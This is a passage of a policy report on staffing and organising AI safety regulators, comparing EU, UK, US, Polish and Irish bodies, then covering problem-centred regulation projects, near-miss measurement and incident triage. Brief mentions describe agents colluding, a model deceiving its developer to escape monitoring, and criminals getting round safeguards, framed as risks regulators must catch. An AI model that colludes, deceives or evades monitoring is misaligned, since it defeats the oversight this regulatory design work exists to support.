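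Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside developers' laboratories. Staff would see decisions as companies made them, and each team would in effect be a unit built around one company. But if a 36-person unit moved all its staff into 10 laboratories, each laboratory would get three or four people and nobody would be left to compare the companies. The risk of capture would also be higher than in any arrangement discussed so far, because staff would spend every working day among the people they supervise.

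### Proposals to move the work to an agency or a competence centre

In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three ways for the Commission to organise enforcement. It could keep the work in one of its own departments, as it does now, which gives it the most control. It could give the work to an agency at arm's length and lose much of that control. The researchers preferred a mixture, in which a Commission department works closely with one or more agencies, because they thought it was the most likely to keep working through shocks and changes in the technology.

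Independence is the best reason for involving an agency. ABC News notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have irked President Trump. The Commission would impose any fine on OpenAI or Google, and it also negotiates trade with the United States. An agency could find it easier to ignore American pressure. But if testers moved to the agency and lawyers stayed in the Commission, work now handed between two units would have to pass between two organisations, each with its own director and priorities. Novelli and colleagues based their preference on research about EU agencies in general, so it is a reasoned guess about AI enforcement.

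Novelli and colleagues' proposal for national authorities fits a small regulator better. A country could create a new AI agency, which would attract specialists but take years to establish and might know little about banks or hospitals. It could give the work to an existing regulator, which knows its own sector but may neglect others. Or it could set up a "competence centre" inside an existing regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists form a temporary or permanent team for each case. They favoured the third option for Germany. They suggested the financial regulator, BaFin, as one possible host because banks have used machine learning for decades and their supervisors have experience of testing it.

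A competence centre with temporary case teams resembles the arrangement recommended for the illustrative unit, where testers stay in one pool and join cases as needed. Both arrangements work less well if managers let the temporary teams become permanent, because each team would then keep its one tester. Novelli and colleagues also expected the centre to struggle to recruit technical staff.

### Expertise without powers in the United Kingdom

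The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. It organises its research teams by risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse, and combines engineers with scientists from the relevant field in each team. A biologist knows which steps in producing a dangerous virus are hard for an amateur, and an engineer can turn those steps into a test and run it on a model. The teams are cross-disciplinary in a narrow sense, because AISI has no law to enforce and so has less need of lawyers and case officers.

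AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. This is well above the €46.5 million budget of the whole AI Office. AISI has enough specialists to put several in each team, which avoids the long queues that would form if the illustrative unit split its three cyber testers. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the British government is investing a further £120 million in the institute. Spread evenly over three years, this would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent.

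The institute is part of the government and has worked closely with the prime minister's office. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet and holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the department for business and science, according to the address on a House of Commons letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). These connections help technical findings reach ministers quickly, but they also make the experts dependent on the goodwill of the government of the day.

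AISI depends on the goodwill of developers too, because it cannot force a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but write that its way of working, which relies on early access, has been under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety.

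The House of Commons select committee wants Parliament to create a separate regulator and keep AISI as a source of expertise. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

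Keeping AISI separate from the regulator protects its researchers' relationship with developers, because a company may show its worst test results only to people who cannot fine it. Australia is considering a similar division, with a new AI safety regulator alongside its AI Safety Institute. A parliamentary committee there also wants to stop regulators from using certain mandatory reports to penalise the company that made them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they found. Adding such a rule to the British proposal would be sensible, because AISI could otherwise lose developers' trust as soon as it passed its first finding to the regulator.

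When testers work in a separate organisation from the regulator, their findings may take longer to reach someone who can act on them. The AI Office has to pass a safety case between two units under one head, whereas the British regulator would have to ask AISI, which has its own research programme. If AISI's cyber team were in the middle of a study, the regulator might wait weeks for an answer, with no shared manager to decide which work came first. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the regulator a right to a fixed amount of AISI's time each year. The regulator would also need some technical staff of its own, because an official who overlooks the footnote about single attempts will not know what to ask AISI.

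Other British proposals call for different kinds of regulator. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single statutory body for all sectors, with the power to test new systems before sale and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single body might not understand how hospitals or law firms use AI. Their objection is strong for ordinary products but weaker for frontier models, because a model's ability to write malicious code is much the same whoever uses it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, proposed a flexible regulator for only the most advanced AI development. It would enforce broad principles instead of detailed rules, so its staff would have to judge each case on its merits.

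The government had not gone that far by October 2026. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government began to examine whether its existing cyber security bill could cover AI incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for, so the two bodies have to agree in advance who does what.

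### A small federal centre and two state laws in the United States

AISI's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads (a plausible figure assumed for illustration), that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

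The government set up the centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Department of Commerce that writes technical standards. Like AISI, the centre tests models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to take part. It has no enforcement unit to which its testers could hand over a case. If they find a dangerous weakness, they can tell the developer and warn other parts of the government.

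The centre has made up for its small staff by borrowing expertise from other agencies. In November 2024 it launched TRAINS, a cross-agency group for national security testing, with members from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health. This matrix structure suits national security testing because much of what an evaluator needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret, and the energy department's laboratories already employ people who are cleared to see it. However, those people still answer to their own agencies. The European Central Bank had trouble getting national authorities to supply enough staff for its bank teams, even though it had a legal mandate to supervise the banks.

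Two US states have given powers to existing bodies. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This resembles the competence centre that Novelli and colleagues proposed for a financial regulator. The new office can learn from colleagues who have examined companies for years, but their experience with bank accounts is poor preparation for testing AI models.

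California divides the work between emergency officials, who learn of an incident first, and prosecutors, who decide whether to sue. Neither group therefore needs a permanent team of model testers until a hard case arrives. The state has chosen to find much of that expertise outside government. One new law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

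California may soon need faster technical advice than this division can supply. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations would let the state set its own safety standards, limit the use of AI to design its successors, and order a developer to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. Emergency officials are used to acting within hours, but somebody has to tell them whether the model is the cause and whether a shutdown would stop the harm. An outside auditor on an ordinary contract may not be available at night. If the state adopts the shutdown power, it should have at least a few testers on call.

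### National authorities in Poland and Ireland

Each EU country can decide how to organise its supervision of AI systems. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) reports that by early 2026, nine of the 27 had formally named their authorities and ten more were in the process. Most spread the work among existing regulators, and France planned to involve 14.

Poland plans to give all AI oversight to one new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. The Polish government argued that AI specialists are scarce, and that separate regulators would waste money by each building a team and would compete for the same few people. If a country spreads 10 AI testers over 14 regulators, at least four regulators get none. A regulator with only one tester will have a long queue of tests, and will lose all its testing expertise when that person leaves.

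A single body may know too little about each sector, so the Polish draft law gives sector regulators seats on the commission's board, including the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. This brings expertise from several fields to the board, but not necessarily to the staff. The financial supervisor's representative may recognise a mistake about lending only when the finished case reaches the board, after staff have spent months on it. Staff could avoid this by consulting the financial supervisor as soon as a banking case opens.

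Poland's commission would also have limited control over its own staff. Earlier drafts gave it a separate office with its own legal status. After the finance ministry objected to the cost, the draft of February 2026 moved the support staff into the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Króliński points out that the ministry would administer the people, budget and equipment of a commission that is meant to oversee the ministry's policy area independently. The commission would direct the work, but the ministry would probably decide pay and promotion, much as national authorities did for staff in the European Central Bank's teams. If the ministry wanted to attract an AI company to Poland, an official investigating that company would have a reason to be cautious.

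The draft also allows companies to ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the law applies to their product. This would give businesses certainty, but companies would decide how many requests the commission receives. If each opinion took 10 staff-days, for example, 100 requests would take 1,000 staff-days, half the discretionary time of the 36-person unit.

Ireland instead named 13 authorities to enforce the Act and planned a new AI Office to coordinate them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). The Office is supposed to keep enforcement consistent, help the authorities interpret the law, give the public one point of contact and promote innovation. In May 2026 it had a skeleton staff, was looking for a chief executive and was due to open by August.

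The Irish regulators specialise by sector, so a bank's loan software can go to people who understand lending. Some also know AI well already. Over four years the Data Protection Commission dealt with 180 AI products and services, and a quarter of its supervision team's matters involved AI. But Dale Sunderland of the Commission said that data protection law remains its top priority and that it needs more staff and technical expertise. Each of the 13 authorities may similarly put its older duties first and lack the staff for AI work, which would make that work hard for the AI Office to coordinate.

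AI agents are harder for the Irish design to handle because, as Trevor Fitzpatrick of Ireland's central bank warned, their uses and risks may not stay fixed. One agent might move money, read medical letters and choose between job applicants, which could involve three or more authorities. The AI Office could then put one authority in charge and have the others lend staff, but only if they agree. It could also keep a few testers for all 13 authorities to share. Poland's argument about scarce specialists also applies to Ireland, and a shared pool would address much of it while leaving cases with people who know the sector.

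### The bodies compared

The entries for Poland describe the February 2026 draft, and those for Ireland the plans of May 2026.

| Body | Mandate | Staff or budget | Structure and reporting line | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforce rules for general-purpose models and some systems; promote AI | About 145 people, with 35 to just over 40 in the safety unit; names of most case staff not public | Separate legal and technical units inside the Commission | Requests for information, model evaluations, corrective measures, fines |
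| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models and research their risks | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Cross-disciplinary teams built around risks, inside the government | None over developers |
| US federal centre (formerly CAISI) | Test models and develop standards | About $10 million a year | Set up inside the federal standards institute; borrows experts from other agencies | None over developers |
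| New York's AI office | Oversee large frontier developers from January 2027 | Shares a larger department's resources | Specialist office inside the financial regulator | Reporting duties, with fines through the attorney general |
| California's agencies under SB 53 | Receive incident reports and enforce safety rules | Spread over existing agencies | Emergency office and attorney general, with outside auditors to follow | Court penalties; emergency shutdowns proposed |
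| Poland's planned commission | Supervise AI systems in all sectors | Staff to come from the digital ministry | Mixed board of sector regulators, with staff under the ministry | Enforcement of the AI Act for systems; binding opinions |
| Ireland's AI Office | Coordinate 13 authorities; promote AI | Skeleton staff | Central office between sector specialists | Mainly coordination; the 13 authorities enforce |

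## Running a small team on one chosen problem

A regulator can do all its routine work well and still fail to reduce a serious harm. Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police officer who teaches public management at Harvard, has spent three decades developing a method for such cases, called problem-centred regulation. Managers assign a small temporary team to one specific harm and close the project once the harm has fallen far enough. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency adopted this method.

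The idea came from policing. In 1979 Herman Goldstein, an American scholar, complained that police forces paid more attention to how they worked than to what they achieved. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* retells a news story he used as an example, in which British bus drivers smiled and waved as they drove past waiting passengers. A company representative said drivers could not keep to the timetable if they had to stop. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if its staff read every safety report on time but never checked whether models were getting safer.

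### Hospitals and nurses' backs

Sparrow (2000), in *The Regulatory Craft*, contrasts this method with how regulators usually organise their work, by function and by process. Functions, such as law or inspection, need specialists with up-to-date skills. Processes, such as answering complaints, need a fast and reliable routine. Problems need temporary teams, which managers judge by whether a particular harm has fallen.

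Sending more inspectors to a dangerous industry is still routine work. In *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (Australia and New Zealand School of Government, 2023), Sparrow gives the example of a regulator that finds hospitals to be dangerous workplaces and directs thousands of inspections at them. The inspectors do their usual work in a new place. A project would instead take on one specific hazard, such as nurses injuring their backs when they lift patients without proper equipment. A team could change the equipment and working practices, and would probably see a large fall in injuries within a year or two.

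Targeted inspection can still be worthwhile, as the lottery among dangerous American workplaces showed. Projects are for harms that remain after routine work. In *Problem-oriented policing*, Sparrow (2018) describes asking senior regulators which risks would still be poorly controlled if all their programmes ran perfectly. They usually name six kinds, shown here with invented AI examples.

| Kind of risk | Why routine work misses it | AI example |
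|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | It rarely or never appears in the workload | A model helps a terrorist to make a biological weapon |
| Emerging | It did not exist when the regulator designed its programmes | Different companies' agents begin to collude |
| Invisible | Most cases stay hidden | A developer conceals failed safety tests |
| Adversarial | Opponents adapt to each control | Criminals share new ways round safeguards |
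| Boundary-spanning | Several agencies each control a part of it | An AI-assisted attack on a hospital |
| Persistent | Staff handle each case well, but new ones keep coming | Developers keep omitting the same tests |

The best evidence for the method comes from policing. The review that retells Goldstein's story covered 34 studies and found that crime and disorder fell by 34 per cent overall, compared with ordinary policing. An AI regulator should not expect to measure an effect of that size, because it has far fewer events to count than police, who can count burglaries in one neighbourhood before and after a project.

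### Which problems to accept

Anyone on the staff should be able to nominate a problem, but nominators should not have to lead the project. The most capable staff tend to make the most suggestions, and Sparrow warns that they will stop if each one brings them more work. Managers collect the nominations in one list and compare them. Four tests recur in Sparrow's talks and papers:

- The problem is a harm or a pattern of behaviour in the outside world. "Our case files are badly organised" does not qualify.
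- It matters to the public, and the regulator has a clear duty to reduce it.
- Routine work does not control it adequately.
- It is specific enough for a team to act on, like nurses' back injuries.

The size of a problem matters. Wheller's *Problem Solving Evidence Base* reports that the UK's College of Policing lists taking on too many problems, or problems that are too big, among the common reasons projects fail. A problem that passes all four tests still has to wait until staff are free and it ranks high enough on harm prevented per staff-day. Managers should also write down which factors they will not consider, such as lobbying by the companies involved.

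### The six steps of a project

Sparrow (2012) includes a version of the method used by WorkSafe, a workplace safety regulator. It has six steps:

1. Nominate the problem.
2. Define it precisely, using data to find its causes.
3. Decide how to measure success.
4. Develop a remedy.
5. Carry out the remedy, reviewing and adjusting it at set intervals.
6. Close the project and keep monitoring the problem.

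A team that designs its remedy before choosing a measure will be tempted to measure whether it carried out the plan, though Sparrow says that almost nobody naturally wants to choose the measure first. If the hospital team began by buying hoists, it might count the hoists it delivered and declare success even if nobody used them. If it had already agreed to count back injuries, it could replace the hoists with training and compare the results by the same measure. The EPA's guide to planning a strategy also puts goals and measures before tools, and it ends with a plan for leaving the problem.

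Sparrow's rule of thumb is that analysis takes about a fifth of the effort on a project. Staff need data to find the causes, establish a starting figure and check whether the remedy worked. This usually takes more analysts than an agency has. If the illustrative 36-person unit spent 1,000 of its discretionary days on projects, it would need 200 days of analysis, which is more than the 150 days one person has available in a year. Analysis can also become a substitute for action. Sparrow calls this "risk admiration" and cites colour-coded risk maps that never lead to anything.

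Regulators should close projects as fast as they open them, on average, because unfinished projects keep taking up time. Suppose the unit opens four projects a year, each needing 250 staff-days, but closes only three, and every unfinished project takes 50 staff-days a year. After five years, the five unfinished projects together take 250 staff-days a year, enough for another new project.

Sparrow gives three reasons to close or suspend a project. The harm may have fallen far enough to stop being a priority, the problem may have proved intractable, or a crisis may need the staff. Closing a successful project is hard because public bodies usually reward good work with more money and people for the same task. Some problems take years. Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, actively worked on one for more than five, according to ANZSOG. For a project that long, managers should set dates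 in advance for deciding whether to continue.

### A worked project on untested updates

The figures in this example are illustrative. A case officer in the 36-person unit notices that a developer updated its model in March, but the safeguard tests in its safety report date from January. Training that improves a model's coding can also make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, so the January results may no longer hold. Routine supervision misses this because staff check only that each report contains safeguard tests. The officer nominates the problem on a single page and goes back to supervising developers.

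The managers accept the nomination and appoint four people for nine months. Another case officer leads the project and spends 90 staff-days on it. A tester who specialises in safeguards spends 72, a second tester, who is trained in statistics, spends 48 on the analysis, and a lawyer spends 30. The total is 240 staff-days, or 12 per cent of the unit's 2,000 discretionary days.

| Step | When | Staff-days | Result |
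|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Months 1–2 | 70 | 24 of 60 updates went untested |
| Choose the measure | Month 2 | 20 | Target of 10 per cent untested |
| Develop a remedy | Month 3 | 30 | Automatic tests after every update |
| Carry it out and review it | Months 4–9 | 110 | 9 of 30 untested, then 3 of 30 |
| Close the project | End of month 9 | 10 | Random checks every quarter |

The team defines an update as any change to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its safety filters or its tools. The unit's 12 developers made 60 updates in the previous six months but reported tests of the updated version for only 24. The lawyer drafts Article 91 requests about the other 36. The answers show that developers had tested 12 of these without reporting it. The remaining 24, or 40 per cent of all updates, reached customers untested. Most of the untested updates came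 from four developers whose internal rules require new tests only when a model's capabilities increase. A better reporting form would therefore have resolved only 12 of the 36 cases.

The team measures success by the share of updates that developers release without testing the safeguards. The target is 10 per cent or less in the last three months of the project. Developers could meet this target with trivial tests, so the safeguards tester also tries a standard set of dangerous requests on six updated models. The second target is that no more than one of the six refuses noticeably less often than its developer reported.

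The team first asks the four developers to run a fixed set of tests automatically after every update. Over the next three months, 9 of 30 updates still go untested, and 7 of these come from two companies. The lawyer warns both companies that the unit will use Article 92 to evaluate any model they update without testing. In the last three months, only 3 of 30 updates go untested, and one of the six models performs worse than its developer reported. The team keeps the same measure when it changes the remedy, so the managers can compare all three periods.

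If the share of untested updates had stayed at 40 per cent, three or fewer in 30 would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. That calculation treats each update as independent, but a company may use one rule to decide whether to test a dozen of them, so the team should also check that the four developers have rewritten their rules. Sparrow compares this kind of evidence to repairing a watch. Someone who replaces a broken spring and sees the watch run again does not need 50 other watches for comparison.

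The managers wrote the closing rule before the team started. The project closes as a success after nine months if it meets both targets. If more than 30 per cent of updates are still untested at that point, it closes as a failure, and the lawyers treat the remaining companies as ordinary enforcement cases. For any other result, the director may extend the project once, by three months and 60 staff-days. In a crisis the director may suspend the project, but must set a date for deciding whether to resume.

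After the problem is closed, a case officer checks 10 randomly chosen updates each quarter, and the managers reconsider the problem if three or more of the 10 are untested. If developers went back to leaving 12 of 30 updates untested, the check would lead the managers to reconsider 88 per cent of the time. If only three of 30 were untested, it would do so about 3 per cent of the time.

### Politics and fixed duties

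Baldwin and Black argue that choosing and defining problems is unavoidably political. In the worked example, managers could have called the missing tests a reporting failure, and developers would hardly have objected to a better form. Calling them a safety failure led to demands that may delay profitable releases. Baldwin and Black also note that organisations sometimes match a problem to a solution for incidental reasons. For example, a unit with many testers may think every problem needs more testing.

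Sparrow accepts that describing a problem takes instinct as well as analysis. Managers can publish their criteria, the problems they chose and their reasons, and keep a record of the nominations they rejected. Ministers can then argue about the priorities in public, which is better than privately asking the regulator to leave one company alone.

Fixed duties are a more practical obstacle. Sparrow reproduces a 1998 list from Florida's environmental agency of ten reasons why problem-solving is "impossible". The first is that staff see it as extra work, so their other tasks, which have deadlines, come first. Joe Dear, a former head of OSHA, said, only half joking, that the method should carry a warning that it is harder than anyone can imagine.

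In ANZSOG's *How regulators can benefit from a focus on risk* (2019), Sparrow says that projects complement a regulator's core processes and that a backlog in those processes soon becomes a public embarrassment. He also admits that problem-solving is often fragile when its champions leave. In ANZSOG's *Bringing regulators together to strengthen risk-based regulation practice* (2026), he names the lack of formal management structures as one of the main obstacles. The illustrative unit can reduce the danger by putting the 240 days in its annual plan and reassigning the project leader's developers to a colleague for nine months.

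That works only if the unit has enough staff days, and with 24 developers to supervise it would not. If automatic test results saved three days of supervision a year for each of 12 developers, the unit would gain 36 days a year. It would need almost seven years to recover the 240 days the project takes, so the reduction in harm has to justify the work.

### Measuring harms that have not happened

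Warner (2025), in *Recognising, Responding, Readying*, objects that Sparrow's approach relies on past patterns to identify problems, which may fail when technology changes quickly. Warner, a strategy adviser at Maritime New Zealand, recommends running several small experiments at once, each designed to do little damage if it fails. The team could have done this within its project by trying automatic tests at two developers and a different remedy at the other two. Sparrow's list also includes catastrophic and emerging risks, for which he recommends imagining new dangers and learning from other countries.

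The method is harder to apply to rare catastrophes because, like fatal airliner crashes, they happen too seldom for a count to show quickly whether a project has worked. Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, adds that long periods without a disaster tend to produce calls for less regulation. So the team needs to measure something else that changes before anyone is hurt.

One candidate measure is the number of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines these as events that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that AI incidents had no agreed definition as of July 2025. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* describes a public database with more than 1,200 incidents and near misses, but a project needs a narrower count tied to one path on the risk map.

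Suppose three safeguards stand between a criminal and dangerous help from a model, and each fails independently one time in 10. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 27 will get past exactly two safeguards and one will get past all three. The team can count the near misses. If each safeguard starts to fail one time in five, near misses rise to 96 and successful attempts to eight. A rise in near misses therefore gives an early warning, but it understates how much the danger has grown, and there is no warning if one trick defeats all three safeguards at once.

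The number of near misses that a developer detects also depends on how hard it looks. If it detects 20 per cent of 100 near misses, it reports 20. If it then improves its monitoring and detects 60 per cent of 50, it reports 30, although the real number has halved. Sparrow recommends measuring the detection rate separately, for instance by testing the detection system. With the developer's agreement, the unit's testers could make 20 harmless imitation attacks without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff catch 12, the detection rate is roughly 60 per cent, and a developer that reported 30 near misses probably had about 50.

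The team can also measure the share of safeguards that independent testers have examined. If the risk map lists 20 safeguards against biological misuse and testers have examined five, the share is 25 per cent. Developers could raise it by offering their strongest safeguards first, so the unit should choose which ones to test at random and report how many worked. A test result should expire when the developer updates the model; otherwise the share would stay high while the evidence went out of date. A project might close once testers had examined 15 of the 20 safeguards and developers had repaired those that failed, but the unit would still reserve some staff time each year for biological misuse.

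## Sorting incidents, complaints and alerts as they arrive

While a project team spends months on one problem, reports of others keep arriving, and some may describe an attack that is still going on. A regulator therefore needs triage, which means quickly sorting reports by urgency and seriousness before anyone investigates them fully. The illustrative 36-person unit has 600 staff-days a year for incident intake, equal to the total available time of four people.

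### Where the reports come from

Developers' reports usually contain the most detail, because outsiders can rarely see what a model did. Under the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the first report describes the harm, the events that led to it, the model's part in it and the developer's response. A full analysis of the causes can come later. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that takes six months to resolve produces at least eight documents for staff to read.

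People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which has a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. They have had legal protection only since August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

Members of the public have to identify themselves when they complain, and the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints only about AI systems that the EU AI Office supervises, not about general-purpose models. Companies that build on another provider's model have a separate channel, but that provider can gain access to the complaint file when it defends itself (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, 2026). Few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on, so staff should take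 seriously the complaints they do receive.

The EU's Scientific Panel can send a qualified alert about a model if a simple majority of its members agree. Other agencies and journalists are also useful sources. The Code expects developers to look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and a regulator can do the same. If a newspaper describes a serious incident that the developer has not reported, staff can investigate both the incident and the failure to report it.

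### Deadlines for developers and regulators

| Law or code | Incident | Developer's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
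| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

In both states, a developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the developer must still report the incident to the state's AI office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

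The states' short deadlines apply to few incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition, but also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it probably would not count as a loss of control in either state. Under the EU Code, a serious cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt.

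These deadlines for developers achieve little if the regulator doesn't read the reports. California's reporting law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's emergency office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's reports optional. New York makes the same distinction. A small office can limit its work by skipping the public's reports, but it could then miss an incident that a developer has not noticed or does not want to report.

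Under the European Commission's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office must process an alert from the Scientific Panel within two weeks of receiving all the information. It must then either use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert.

### How the US nuclear regulator grades safety problems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used colours to grade safety problems at nuclear power stations since 2000. The current rules are in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026). An inspector first identifies what the plant's operator did wrong. If a pump has failed because of a poor maintenance procedure, the NRC grades the procedure by the danger that the broken pump created, but it gives no colour to trivial mistakes.

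For many of the other problems, the NRC estimates how much the mistake raised the yearly chance of core damage above the plant's normal risk. Core damage means severe damage to the reactor's fuel.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Routine inspection continues |
| White | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Extra inspection |
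| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The most intensive supervision |

The response also depends on the plant's other results. For a large early release of radioactive material, the thresholds are ten times lower.

How long a fault lasts can change its colour. Suppose a broken pump adds 6 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage while it is out of order. If the operator repairs it after one month, the added risk for the year is a twelfth of that, or 5 in a million, which is white. If the operator repairs it after six months, the added risk is 3 in 100,000, which is yellow.

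An inspector can normally settle a green finding without a panel. If the problem may be more serious, a panel makes a preliminary decision, and the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference. The NRC aims to issue its final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem, and the operator can then appeal.

Grading an operator's mistakes is far too slow for an emergency, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a separate procedure to decide how to respond to an accident or malfunction when it happens, and grades the mistakes afterwards. An AI regulator should also separate these decisions, because it may have to help stop an attack months before it can prove who was at fault.

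The NRC also lets inspectors drop an issue if it is unclear whether a requirement applies, finding out would take a lot of work, and the issue would be of very low significance even if the requirement did apply. An AI regulator could use the same test for complaints, with staff asking whether a complaint would matter if true before they check whether it is true.

### What could replace the nuclear number

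Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage by tracing many different faults to that one outcome and estimating how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. AI regulators have no equivalent measure. An AI model could contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or large-scale fraud, which have no common outcome. Developers also change their safeguards every few months, and attackers look for ways round them, so it is harder to estimate how often safeguards will fail.

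One substitute is the number of safeguards that still worked. In the earlier example of three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 10, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. If one safeguard stops working, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and if two do, one in 10. Each loss makes an attempt ten times as likely to succeed, and the NRC's thresholds are also a factor of ten apart. Real safeguards are rarely independent, so this gives only a rough grade. However, the NRC also defines its colours in words, by how much of the safety margin remains, and has a method for findings that it cannot grade by numbers alone.

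A regulator could also base a threshold on past performance. The NRC also tracks indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* explains that it set the line between green and white so that 95 per cent of reactors were on the better, green side. An AI regulator could count how many times agents exceed their permissions per million tasks. Twelve developers are too few for a 95 per cent line, but two years of quarterly figures would give 96 results, and the regulator could set the threshold to separate out the worst five. This method identifies unusual results rather than dangerous ones, so carelessness will look normal if every developer is careless.

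### A procedure for the 36-person unit

A case officer confirms receipt of each report the day it arrives and gives the sender a reference number. The officer then looks for other reports of the same event and merges them into one file. The file should record how many people complained and whether they learned of the problem independently, because 50 complaints repeating one social media post are weaker evidence than accounts from two separate witnesses.

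The officer next assumes the report is true and sets its level according to how severe the harm would be, how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Level | When it applies | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The harm could be deadly or permanent and may still be spreading | Call the developer within two hours |
| Urgent | Such harm is possible but not known to be under way, or the law sets a short deadline | Assign a case officer within one working day |
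| Routine | The harm is limited but affects many people or suggests a breach of the law | Assess within 20 working days |
| Recorded | The problem would be minor even if the report were true | Tell the sender and keep the report |

The times are illustrative. The levels are simple rules instead of combined scores, to avoid the ranking errors of a risk matrix.

Staff should use a report's credibility to decide what to do first, but not to set its level. If an anonymous message claims that someone is stealing a model, staff should call the developer at once, although they would need better evidence before ordering the developer to do anything. If they lowered the level because the sender was unknown, they might not check the claim until the theft was complete.

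Any member of staff can raise a level alone, but lowering one takes two people. The two-hour response requires somebody to be on call at night and at weekends. If the unit's 12 case officers take turns, each is on call for a little over four weeks a year.

### Four reports

The first report in this example is real, and the other three are invented.

| Report | Harm if true | Credibility | Level |
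|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face | Severe, possibly spreading, partly irreversible | High | Immediate |
| An anonymous employee writes that a developer skipped its biological safety tests | Severe, not known to be under way | Unknown | Urgent |
| The Scientific Panel sends an alert about a new model's cyber capabilities | Severe, not known to be under way | High | Urgent |
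| 340 people complain that a chatbot does not tell users it is a machine | Limited, widespread, reversible | High | Routine |

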